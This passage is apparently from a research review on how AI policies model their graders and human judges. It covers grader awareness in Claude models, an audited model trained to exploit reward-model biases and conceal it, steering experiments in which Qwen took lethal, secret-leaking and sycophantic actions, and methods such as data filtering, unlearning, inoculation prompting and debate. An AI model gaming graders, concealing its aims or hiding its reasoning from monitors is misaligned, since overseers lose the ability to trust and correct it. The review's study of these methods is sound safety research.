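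Adding or subtracting a direction in this way is called steering. Here it shows that the description had captured something about the reward that guided the model's choice. But the model's behavior in this setup was brittle, and the formula stated the reward explicitly, whereas in real training a model has to infer what the grader rewards.

### Grader awareness in Claude

Some early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned openly about a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a training task that involved adding a post to a shop's social media schedule. Nothing in the task mentioned a grader, but the model's reasoning listed what "the grader probably checks". Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model.

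To look for unspoken references to a grader, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each into text, and had a Claude model judge whether the text referred to a grader. About 5 percent of episodes contained such references even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In 0.5 percent of all episodes, including those with prompts that did mention grading, the model seemed to adapt its behavior to exploit the grader.

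These figures are rough. The true share could be higher, because fifty tokens are a small part of a long episode, or lower, because the translator can invent references to graders. The 5 percent is also an average over training and may not represent the final model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, goes further. Its researchers compared two groups of coding environments. In one, they judged that the model was at high risk of exploiting a grader that was itself a language model, and in the other they judged the risk low. They approached the subject in several ways:

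- **Descriptions of activations.** References to graders were more common in the high-risk environments, and signs of exploiting the grader appeared almost only there. Most references seemed to reflect a passive belief that someone or something would grade the work.
- **Probes.** A probe is a simple measurement on activations that indicates whether a concept is present. The researchers recorded activations at the end of the words "The Assistant is writing code" and again at the end of a version that added, for example, that a language model would grade the style. The difference between the two gives a direction for grader awareness. Activations from the high-risk environments lay closer to such directions, especially in episodes where the descriptions had mentioned a grader.
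- **Sparse autoencoders.** These failed to measure grader awareness at all. The researchers suspect that the concept is too complex to be a single feature, or that their way of interpreting features missed it.
- **A monitor that reads the model's reasoning.** It flagged far fewer episodes than the descriptions did.

In the high-risk environments, grader awareness increased during training according to both the descriptions and the reasoning monitor. That fits the trend in the o3 checkpoints, although the measurements are very different.

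A model can be aware of a grader without relying on that awareness, so the researchers also steered the model away from it. They subtracted grader-awareness directions from the activations, gently enough that output quality hardly suffered. In what it wrote for users, the model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. The reward for behavior also fell, most of all when they subtracted the direction that most specifically represented exploiting a language model judge through style.

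This is direct evidence that a policy's representation of its grader was helping it to earn reward. However, the researchers studied another version of the model, which differed from the final Claude Mythos 5 in ways that could change the results. Steering also mostly affected the style and presentation of the solutions rather than their content. The researchers found no serious increase in misaligned behavior when they suppressed grader awareness, and they didn't test whether strengthening it would make the model cheat more.

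Grader awareness was low when Anthropic staff used the model for coding, which suggests that something about the training environments brings it out. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly. Other features of the prompts must therefore also drive these habits.

The published figures on unspoken awareness date from May and June 2026. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still covers spoken grader awareness as a separate topic in its review of training data. It also reports that the new model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, a drop in spoken references to graders will become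 less and less reassuring.

### Auditing a model with a known secret

Nobody knows in advance whether Claude relies on a model of its grader, so a method that finds no reliance might have missed it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues addressed this problem by building a model with a hidden property they knew about and having teams audit it. The open model from Sheshadri and colleagues replicates that model.

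Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained in two stages. It first learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. That left five biases that it knew about but had not been trained to exploit. Højmark and colleagues report that models with such beliefs act on them, which 47 separate habits could not explain.

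An auditor may notice chocolate in an omelette recipe and still not know why the model put it there. To succeed, the auditor has to discover that the model is knowingly exploiting reward models' errors. In earlier work, success depended on access to the training data, where an auditor could find the fictional study. Developers have access to their own models' training data, but outside auditors often don't.

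Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to AI agents with different sets of tools:

| What the agent could use | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversation with the model and descriptions of its activations | Could find the cause without any training data |
| Sparse autoencoders, with or without training data | No reliable improvement |
| Search of all training data | Descriptions of activations raised the success rate |
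| Search of the first stage's training data only | Did well by search alone, and descriptions added nothing |

In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Surprisingly, the third and fourth rows show that agents did better with less data. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, because they expected misbehavior to come from there. They found the fictional study almost at once when they had only the first stage.

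The descriptions helped agents explain the model's odd behaviors but not find significantly more of them. They also varied with the layer the translators were trained on. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from a later layer mentioned only the individual biases. An auditor who had picked the later layer might have concluded that the model had many strange habits but did not model its grader.

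This was probably an easier case than one that arises naturally. The model had been given plain-English statements that reward models have biases, and a translator trained from a copy of the model could reproduce that wording. A policy that learns its grader's preferences from rewards alone may represent them in a form that no familiar phrase describes.

### From the grader to the user

When a chatbot trains on its users' feedback, the user is the grader, so whatever the chatbot represents about the user is part of its model of its grader. An auditor who suspects that the chatbot tracks some attribute, such as age or occupation, can collect conversations in which the attribute is known and fit a probe that predicts it from the activations. An auditor who doesn't know which attribute to look for can instead read descriptions of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such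 descriptions reveal traits the user never states, such as gender or occupation, if the conversation contains clues.

The researchers found one such representation by accident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model already represented a native Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka", well before it replied. It still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions referred to that language long before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

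The cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The model had learned to guess a user's native language because this helped it predict the answer. It learned from examples to imitate, not from anyone's verdicts, so this is a model of users and not an emergent model of judges. Still, it shows that a policy can build a detailed picture of a person from faint clues if its training rewards it for doing so.

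An auditor who finds a representation of the grader in a policy must also test whether the policy uses it. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful urges in users who seemed gullible. If a probe could detect a user's apparent gullibility from the chatbots' activations, that would show that the activations contained the information. To test whether the chatbots relied on it, an auditor would have to change the representation while keeping the conversation the same, and see whether the encouragement stopped.

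### Is a model of an automated grader a model of humans?

The graders in the o3 and Claude experiments were computer programs and language models, not human users. A policy might treat human and automated graders much the same, or quite differently.

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, a 2026 research post, tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. It used 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one said a script would verify the answer and the other said a human would evaluate it. The researchers averaged the differences in the model's activations to get a direction from human to automated grading, then added or subtracted that direction while the model worked on other tasks.

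Steering toward automated grading made the model more willing to take an action that kills an employee in a simulated workplace, and more inclined to seek power and kill in text adventure games. It also gave more answers that it knew to be false on a test of common misconceptions. In some of these cases, it had reasoned that the question looked like trivia, where the popular mistake is often the expected answer. Steering toward a human grader generally had the opposite effects, but it also made the model more sycophantic, and more deceptive and manipulative in the adventure games. The researchers suggest this is because charm can work on a person but not on a script.

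A reply below the post pointed out that the prompts changed two things at once. The script checked whether an answer was correct, while the human judged its overall quality. The reply's author separated them by writing four notes, for a machine or a human (M or H) that judges correctness or quality (C or Q), and computing two directions from the activations:

who grades = [ (MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ) ] / 2

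what is graded = [ (MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ) ] / 2

The two add up to MC − HQ, the contrast in the original post. The original direction had a cosine similarity of 0.66 to the first and 0.76 to the second, where 1 means identical directions. It had almost no similarity to a direction for merely mentioning that grading takes place.

The reply's author then removed from each direction what it shared with the other and steered with what was left. Each cell gives the result of gentle steering toward the human or quality end, then the result of steering toward the machine or correctness end.

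| Direction | Lethal action | Leaking company secrets | Excess of graded score over real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 13 → 23 |
| Who grades | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 |
| What is graded | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 18 → 15 |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 18 → 17 |

Harmful actions depended on what the grader was judging, while reward hacking depended on who the grader was. Steering along a random direction changed the leak rate by 16 points, as much as the original direction did, so only the 42-point change in the third row stands out. With stronger steering, a random direction changed the leak rate by 46 points.

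It isn't clear that Qwen has a model of a grader. Its reasoning rarely mentions one, and the researchers guess that they triggered a collection of bad habits tied to test-like settings, which they compare to a change of persona. Part of the original direction was also unrelated to grading, since it had a similarity of 0.54 to the difference between a computer program archiving an answer and a person archiving it. A commenter on the post cited the finetuning experiments on o3 as evidence that larger models do have a coherent awareness of graders, and argued that results from a model without it may not carry over to them.

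The reply's distinction helps with the question about humans, because what a grader rewards matters more than what it is made of. An automated grader's scores can reflect a great deal about how people judge, or very little:

| Grader | What a policy could learn about it | How much of this concerns people |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Which cases the tests cover | Only what programmers think to check |
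| Reward model | Which answers score well | Most of it, since the scores predict raters' verdicts, though some are quirks such as a liking for extra spaces |
| Language model with a rubric | How it applies the rubric | A good deal, since it learned its standards largely from human writing |
| A chatbot's own user | What this person likes to hear | All of it |

The late o3 checkpoint described in its reasoning a grader that ran unit tests. As it became more sensitive to the grader, it changed little in how it weighed users against OpenAI's leadership, which suggests that it was learning about a scoring program rather than people in general. Claude is a more ambiguous case, because drawing attention to one's own good conduct has no effect on a unit test but works on a grader that reads the way a person does. A policy that learns to do this for a language model judge has probably also learned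 something about human readers.

Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about independent checks therefore applies more to a policy that has learned what a reward model scores highly than to one that has learned which cases the unit tests cover. A programmer who reads the code can still catch the problem in the unit-test case, but with a reward model the programmer may share the raters' blind spots.

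## Can a policy's model of its judges be removed?

A developer who finds that a chatbot flatters the users who reward flattery could keep information about people out of training, destroy the part of the network that represents what users like, or leave that representation in place and stop it from affecting answers. These responses correspond to the three senses of removal.

### Withholding information about people

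Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system should model people either very well or not at all, so developers should decide early which to aim for. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They also want more research on safety methods that don't need human models, such as measuring a system's side effects or containing it. Some methods built on human feedback might still work if an algorithm supplied the feedback instead.

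Verifiable rewards keep human judgment out of the score, but the policy they train has usually already been trained on a lot of human writing. A program that learns Go by playing against itself uses neither, but few useful tasks are so self-contained. Even the transit system in Kumar and Garrabrant's example is for people to use, so it's hard to describe the problem without saying where they live and how long they will wait.

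Paul Christiano, who worked on the early RLHF experiments, considered in 2021 whether hiding information about people would prevent the human simulator, the reporter that answers with what a person would believe. He granted that it would if the system had no such information at all. But he advised against relying on it, for several reasons:

- **Tasks leak facts about people.** Anything people have made reveals something about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A human simulator can use these scraps to predict answers, while an honest reporter may have no use for them.
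- **Human answers supply the missing information.** People have to train the reporter on their own answers, and those answers may be enough to infer how people picture the world.
- **Secrecy is a weak basis for safety.** The method works only as long as a fixed set of facts stays hidden from a system that keeps getting better at inferring them.
- **Ignorance is hard to measure.** One could train an adversary, a second network that tries to extract facts about people from the system's internal states. But if the adversary already knows those facts, its success proves nothing. If it knows very little, the system might encode the facts in a form that the adversary can't read. A strict measurement would require repeating the training in worlds where people are different.

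The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback illustrate the second objection. Filtering the pretraining data could not have stopped them from learning to target users who liked red, because the link between that color and the ratings existed only in the simulation.

Christiano accepted that hiding information defeats his specific arguments for why honest reporting is hard to train, and said he might return to the idea if everything else failed. He was more hopeful about making the training process too complex for a policy to predict, by having other AI systems take part in it. He compared this to hiding a secret key rather than hiding how a code works.

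### Can a system know too little about people?

Kumar and Garrabrant warn that a system with accurate models of people is close to one that manipulates them. Garrabrant explained why in a 2021 debate with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had also led the work on learning people's biases. With enough research, Garrabrant said, people might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that is thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. An overseer has a much clearer line to enforce if the system isn't supposed to think about people at all.

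Removal is difficult because oversight itself teaches a system about people. Shah initially thought that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task. A physics system would learn little and a sales system would learn a lot, whoever trained it. Garrabrant pointed out that overseers often judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer. Whether a physics result is correct has little to do with who checks it, but feedback on reasoning also conveys how the overseers think. Shah agreed, and guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people (a number he said he had made up), while a sales system would get perhaps 1 percent more.

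Without that feedback, the system has to discover how to reason through long trial and error, which both compared to evolution, and it may end up reasoning in ways that nobody understands. The developer has then reduced the risk of manipulation but accepted the risk that the system has learned to think in the wrong way and nobody can tell. Garrabrant thought these risks were too different to rank with any confidence. He wanted work on both kinds of system, especially those without human models, because so few people were working on them.

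Shah also doubted that keeping a system ignorant of people would protect them for long. A system that is somewhat smarter than people but knows nothing about them would have trouble deceiving them. A vastly smarter one that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the outside world, and could quickly learn about the people in it without ever having been taught to do what they want. Shah judged training with oversight to be over a hundred times more likely to work. Garrabrant agreed that developers couldn't avoid human models forever, but hoped that a system confined to science could first produce some technology that made the remaining problem easier.

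Much of the disagreement between Garrabrant and Shah is about how well people can read a system's internal states. Anthropic's researchers have since tried to separate a model's passive belief that someone will grade its work from its attempts to exploit the grader. This is an early, error-prone version of the distinction Garrabrant thought was out of reach, and it gives Shah's side some support.

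### Filtering what a model reads

Nobody has trained a capable language model without information about people, but researchers have withheld narrower subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model drew up a list of key terms, and the strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them, or 8 to 9 percent of the total. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining documents.

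The filtered models were about as good as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. After 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the forbidden material, they still did worse on that material than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed after a few hundred steps at most. But when a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use the passage.

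Filtering can be more precise than this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

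However, the filtered models could still recognize medical text. A probe on their activations distinguished medical tokens from others nearly as well as a probe on an unfiltered model did, although the filtered models were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. If filtering out knowledge of judges had the same effect, a policy might still detect that someone was evaluating it, even without a model of that person's preferences. Training on the person's verdicts could then teach it those preferences.

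These results probably don't carry over to knowledge of people in general. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering works for biology, but that other teams had much less success filtering out toxic text, and that removing it sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behavior. They suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not broad tendencies, such as toxicity, that require no such knowledge.

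A policy's model of its judges probably includes both knowledge and tendencies. Novels, product reviews, forum arguments and letters of apology all show that people like to hear they are right, and a filter that removed every such text would leave very little to train on. Flattering someone also takes little knowledge, so it looks more like a tendency than like specialist knowledge such as virology.

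Text about graders is a more promising target for filtering. Descriptions of how an AI company scores its models, or of the known biases of reward models, are precise and make up a tiny part of what a model reads. Such text can affect behavior. The late o3 checkpoint and the audited version of Claude Haiku 3.5 both acted on information about graders from documents. Filtering it out would remove one source of information about judges, but would not affect what a policy learns from its own scores.

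### Cutting out the representation

If a model has already learned about people, developers could try to find the part of the network that represents them and disable it. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, did something close to this in 20 open models, though their aim was to find out whether language models use the same machinery to reason about minds and to interpret language:

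1. They gave each model short stories that require reasoning about someone's mental state. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, and Mia moves them to a drawer. The model has to say where Tom will look first.
2. They gave it control stories without a mind to reason about, such as one about a printed bus schedule that is now out of date.
3. They picked out the units in the network whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1 percent of all units.
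4. They set those units to zero and tested the model again. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of units that responded least to the difference.

Disabling the mental-state units made the models worse at reasoning about minds and at pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. The models also got worse at tracking where objects were, to a similar degree. Their performance on tests of grammar and simple inference showed no clear decline, but the study could not establish that pragmatics suffered more than general language.

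Most of the decline seems to come from disabling that many units anywhere, rather than these units in particular. On the scale of the researchers' regression, disabling these units had an effect of 0.25 on reasoning about minds, only 0.06 more than disabling the comparison units. For pragmatics, the effect was 0.30, only 0.07 more than for the comparison units. The researchers call their evidence suggestive, and the results also depended on which stories they used to find the units.

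Still, the overlap with pragmatics suggests that human models may be hard to remove without damaging other abilities. A user who writes "this is a bit long" wants a shorter answer, and a chatbot that can't represent what people want may not realize that. The units in this study also relate to minds in general. A policy could have a separate representation of what its grader rewards, or simply a habit of writing long, confident answers, and either could remain after those units are removed.

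### Does removed knowledge come back?

Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a well-known example, pushes the network's internal activity on forbidden text toward a random direction while leaving its activity on other text unchanged. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared RMU with moving the knowledge into parts that developers can delete, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*.

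They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The researchers added new experts and let hazardous text update only those, while they trained the original experts to work without them. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light version of RMU to the remaining model. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 percent. The further training used 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which the researchers had removed the life-science material.

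| Model | Original | RMU, before → after further training | Deleted experts, before → after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

After RMU, most of the knowledge came back even though nobody retaught it, so RMU must have suppressed it rather than erased it. An auditor who tested the model right after unlearning would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

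The comparison somewhat favors deleting experts, because Jin and colleagues put the experts back for the further training and deleted them again afterward, so anything relearned about the subject would mostly collect there. This shows that a developer can keep training a model without restoring the knowledge, but not that someone else would fail to restore it once the experts are gone. Deletion also damaged knowledge of neighboring subjects. Biology and health make up 15 percent of the questions on a general knowledge test but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the drop in the model's score. Knowledge of people is related to far more subjects than hazardous biology is, so deleting it could do wider damage.

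Developers can instead confine knowledge to removable parts from the start. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia, with some neurons and attention heads reserved for biology. Articles labeled as biology updated only those parts, which the researchers set to zero after training. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to normal then took 92 million tokens of retraining, the same as after strict data filtering, compared with 13 million after the unlearning method RMU. The method slowed learning of everything else by 6 percent.

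In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off left the model with about as little knowledge of that subject as if the subject had been filtered out of its training data. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The method also lets a developer keep the knowledge available to trusted users.

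To confine a model of judges in this way, someone would have to label the training examples that teach it. A virology paper is easy to label, but when a rater picks the clearer and more flattering of two answers, the same comparison teaches the policy about both clarity and the rater. Partial labeling might be enough, since in Shilov and colleagues' experiments with English and Spanish stories, even unlabeled Spanish examples mostly updated the parts of the model reserved for Spanish. But it is unclear whether a policy would separate what it learns about raters from what it learns about quality as well as that, because the two are much more alike than English and Spanish.

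### Changing what earns reward

If the aim is only to keep human checks independent, developers might settle for making the policy's knowledge of its judges useless, most obviously by not rewarding its use. *IR³* (2026) estimates the reward behind a chatbot's behavior and splits it into a clean part and an exploited part. A developer can then retrain the chatbot on the clean part alone or subtract the exploited part as a penalty. Another version sets a limit on exploitation and automatically raises the penalty whenever the chatbot exceeds it.

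Developers also repair the training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes coding agents that passed the tests by looking up the published fix for a bug instead of working out their own. The developers screened the training environments for such loopholes and kept auditing during training. They also turned the cases they found into examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues correctly.

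These methods work only on exploitation that someone has noticed, and Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot switched to a kind of exploitation that their filter had trouble recognizing.

Even a perfect repair may leave reward-seeking in place. Many reinforcement learning algorithms change the probability of an answer according to its advantage:

advantage = reward for this answer − average reward for the policy's answers to the same prompt

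Suppose the repaired grader gives 1 for honest work and 0 for cheating, and a policy cheats in two of its eight attempts at a task. The average reward is 0.75, so honest attempts have an advantage of 0.25 and cheating ones have −0.75. Training makes cheating rarer until all eight attempts are honest, at which point every advantage is 0 and the updates stop.

At that point the policy may value honest work, or it may work honestly only because it believes this grader rewards honesty, as the late o3 checkpoint seemed to. Both policies would earn full reward. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't help if the starting policy was already reward-seeking.

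A developer could try to find tasks on which the two policies behave differently. But a reward-seeking policy does whatever it believes the grader wants, so it loses reward only when that belief is wrong. Penalizing it in those cases may make it less reward-seeking, or may only correct its beliefs about the grader.

### Permitting the behavior during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior. If the training data contains programs that pass only the visible test, the prompt asks for a program that works on that test and fails on everything else. The developers drop the instruction after training.

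The hypothesis is that a model learns less from behavior it was asked for. Training would teach a model to cheat if it cheats without being asked, but would mostly teach it to follow the request if it was told to cheat. Wichers and colleagues therefore expect instructions that bring out the behavior more strongly before training to work better, which gives developers a way to choose one.

In the best cases, the effect is large. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles in which they could tamper with the program that checked their answers. The models exploited this loophole nearly every time when an instruction pointed to it, and almost never without the instruction.

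Other results are weaker. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that inoculated models still cheated in 23 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to the model). Without any countermeasure, the rate was 49.8 percent under the system prompt used in training. The rates for inoculated models also varied a lot between runs.

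Inoculation doesn't erase what the model learned. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under a prompt that described a malicious assistant. The models behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the bad behavior back. Telling them that they write secure code also brought it back to some degree.

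*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. A weakness of inoculation is that anyone can type the instruction used in training. Africa and Holmes replace that instruction with a new token that has no spelling. They teach the model what the token means, use it during training, and delete it before release. In a Qwen model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32 percent of the time after a standard form of inoculation and 0.1 percent of the time after theirs.

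The behavior is still in the network. An attacker with access to the weights can search for strings of text that act like the missing token, and on two of the three models this brought back some or most of the behavior. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides behavior in a region that ordinary inputs don't reach.

They also tested a method that sends the updates from flagged examples into extra parameters and deletes those parameters before release. The table compares the methods when nobody asks for the unwanted behavior. The first row scores how much a model gamed a metric, from 0 to 100, and the other rows show how often a model affirmed a user's wrong answer.

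| Behavior and model | No countermeasure | English instruction | Deleted token | Deleted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, Qwen | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 11.4 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% | 26.2% (unreliable run) |
| Sycophancy, OLMo | 14.9% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 14.2% |

All three methods greatly reduced reward hacking in Qwen. Only the English instruction clearly reduced sycophancy, and only in one of the two models. A possible reason is that developers can delete a token or an instruction before release, but users will still state their opinions, and a policy that has learned to agree with them needs no other cue.

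*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a policy's knowledge of its grader instead of suppressing it. It labels training examples with the strength of their evaluation, so that the model can learn how behavior should change as evaluation gets stricter. The developer can then ask for behavior suited to a stricter evaluation than anyone could carry out in training. The method has so far been tested only in two small proof-of-concept experiments. It also requires the policy to extrapolate toward what a better judge would want. If the policy instead learned what mistakes judges make at each level of evaluation, it would have a more detailed model of its judges than before.

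## Where do the three kinds of model sit in debate?

Debate trains a second policy to tell the judge what the first one got wrong, and leaves the first policy's knowledge of its judges in place. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions that people can't judge without help.

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each gives an answer.
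3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A person reads the debate and picks the winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each to maximize its own chance of winning.

In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and wins if Alice has no answer. The judge doesn't have to weigh every merit of both places, because the debaters pick out the line of argument that matters most. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the answers.

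The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, they hope the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

Debate needs no formula that turns values into choices, because the judge's verdict is the reward. It still involves all three kinds of human model. The theory's mathematical description of the judge is explicit, the network that often stands in for the judge is learned, and what the debaters learn about persuading the judge is emergent.

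### The judge as an algorithm

Irving and colleagues analyze debate by replacing the person with an algorithm H that reads a statement and answers true or false. H must finish in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps can grow only as fast as some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, H can answer only the questions it can solve itself. If Alice makes one statement x about a question q and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win when

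for some x, every y leaves H(q, x, y) = true

Each further turn adds a "for some" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

Counting primes is one such problem. Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion, and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 40 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

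H is an explicit model of a person, and in one respect it makes a stronger assumption than the Boltzmann rule. H never makes a mistake on a question within its ability, whereas a Boltzmann-rational rater can make one on any comparison. The theorem also lets designers choose an H that suits the problem, but a developer has to work with human judges as they are. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but leave open whether people reach it.

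### What the theory assumes about mistakes

Later versions of the theory allow the judge some mistakes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The 2018 analysis gave both debaters unlimited computing power, but in the 2023 version the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. People check only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is.

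One of their examples is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study and puts the chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it at 75 percent. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent, and Bob wins otherwise. Human answers can therefore be random, as long as small changes in them have a limited effect on the result:

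change in the probability of the final answer ≤ K × largest change in the probability of any human answer

If K is 2 and raters' answers shift by at most 1 percentage point, the final probability shifts by at most 2 points. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so checking a task that depends on small differences in raters' opinions takes many judgments.

But if 75 percent of raters see a flaw that isn't there, Alice wins by predicting their mistake, because the theory treats whatever raters say as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real human judgment is likely to be flawed, and they leave open what happens when that judgment is wrong about some questions.

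Their theory also assumes that both debaters can accurately predict how people would answer any question, using what they learned in pretraining or in self-play (training against copies of themselves). The honest debater therefore needs the kind of knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep out of a system.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but to find a range that contains a factor, he would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

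In the new protocol, Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If one part in 100 is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob estimates 99 percent for each, and Alice can gain almost nothing by disputing an estimate.

The drawback is that an honest argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't change the conclusion much. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority verdict holds until a quarter of those studies turn out to be wrong. A mathematical proof is less stable, because one bad step can make it fail. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the paper's definition of stability. Human judgment still decides the last round, and the paper leaves systematic human error to future work. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou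 trained language models with rewards that followed this theory and described the outcome as incentive misalignment.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, tries to account for systematic error in the theory. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge on up to that share of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up despite those errors.

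It is hard to decide which questions to count when estimating how often people are wrong. People might be wrong about 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but about most of the questions that trained debaters steer them toward. Whether the stated model is accurate therefore depends on what the debaters have learned about their judges. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure the share of wrong answers when the right answers are unknown. One reply suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger expert teams who take more time.

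### A network in the judge's place

Judging debates takes a lot of human time, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a network to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. This network is a reward model that scores debates instead of single answers. They argue that it can be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than debating. Developers can check it by showing the same debates to people.

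*AI Safety via Debate* reports one experiment, in which the judge was a network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4 percent accuracy. Two debaters saw the whole image. Each named a digit, and one of them had to lie. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater won on 88.9 percent of images.

The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits. The judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9, whereas its errors on random pixels were more scattered. The debaters chose their pixels with a search procedure that consulted the judge, so they could find its weak points. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules were partly responsible. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to the gap that distinguishes a 5 from an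 8.

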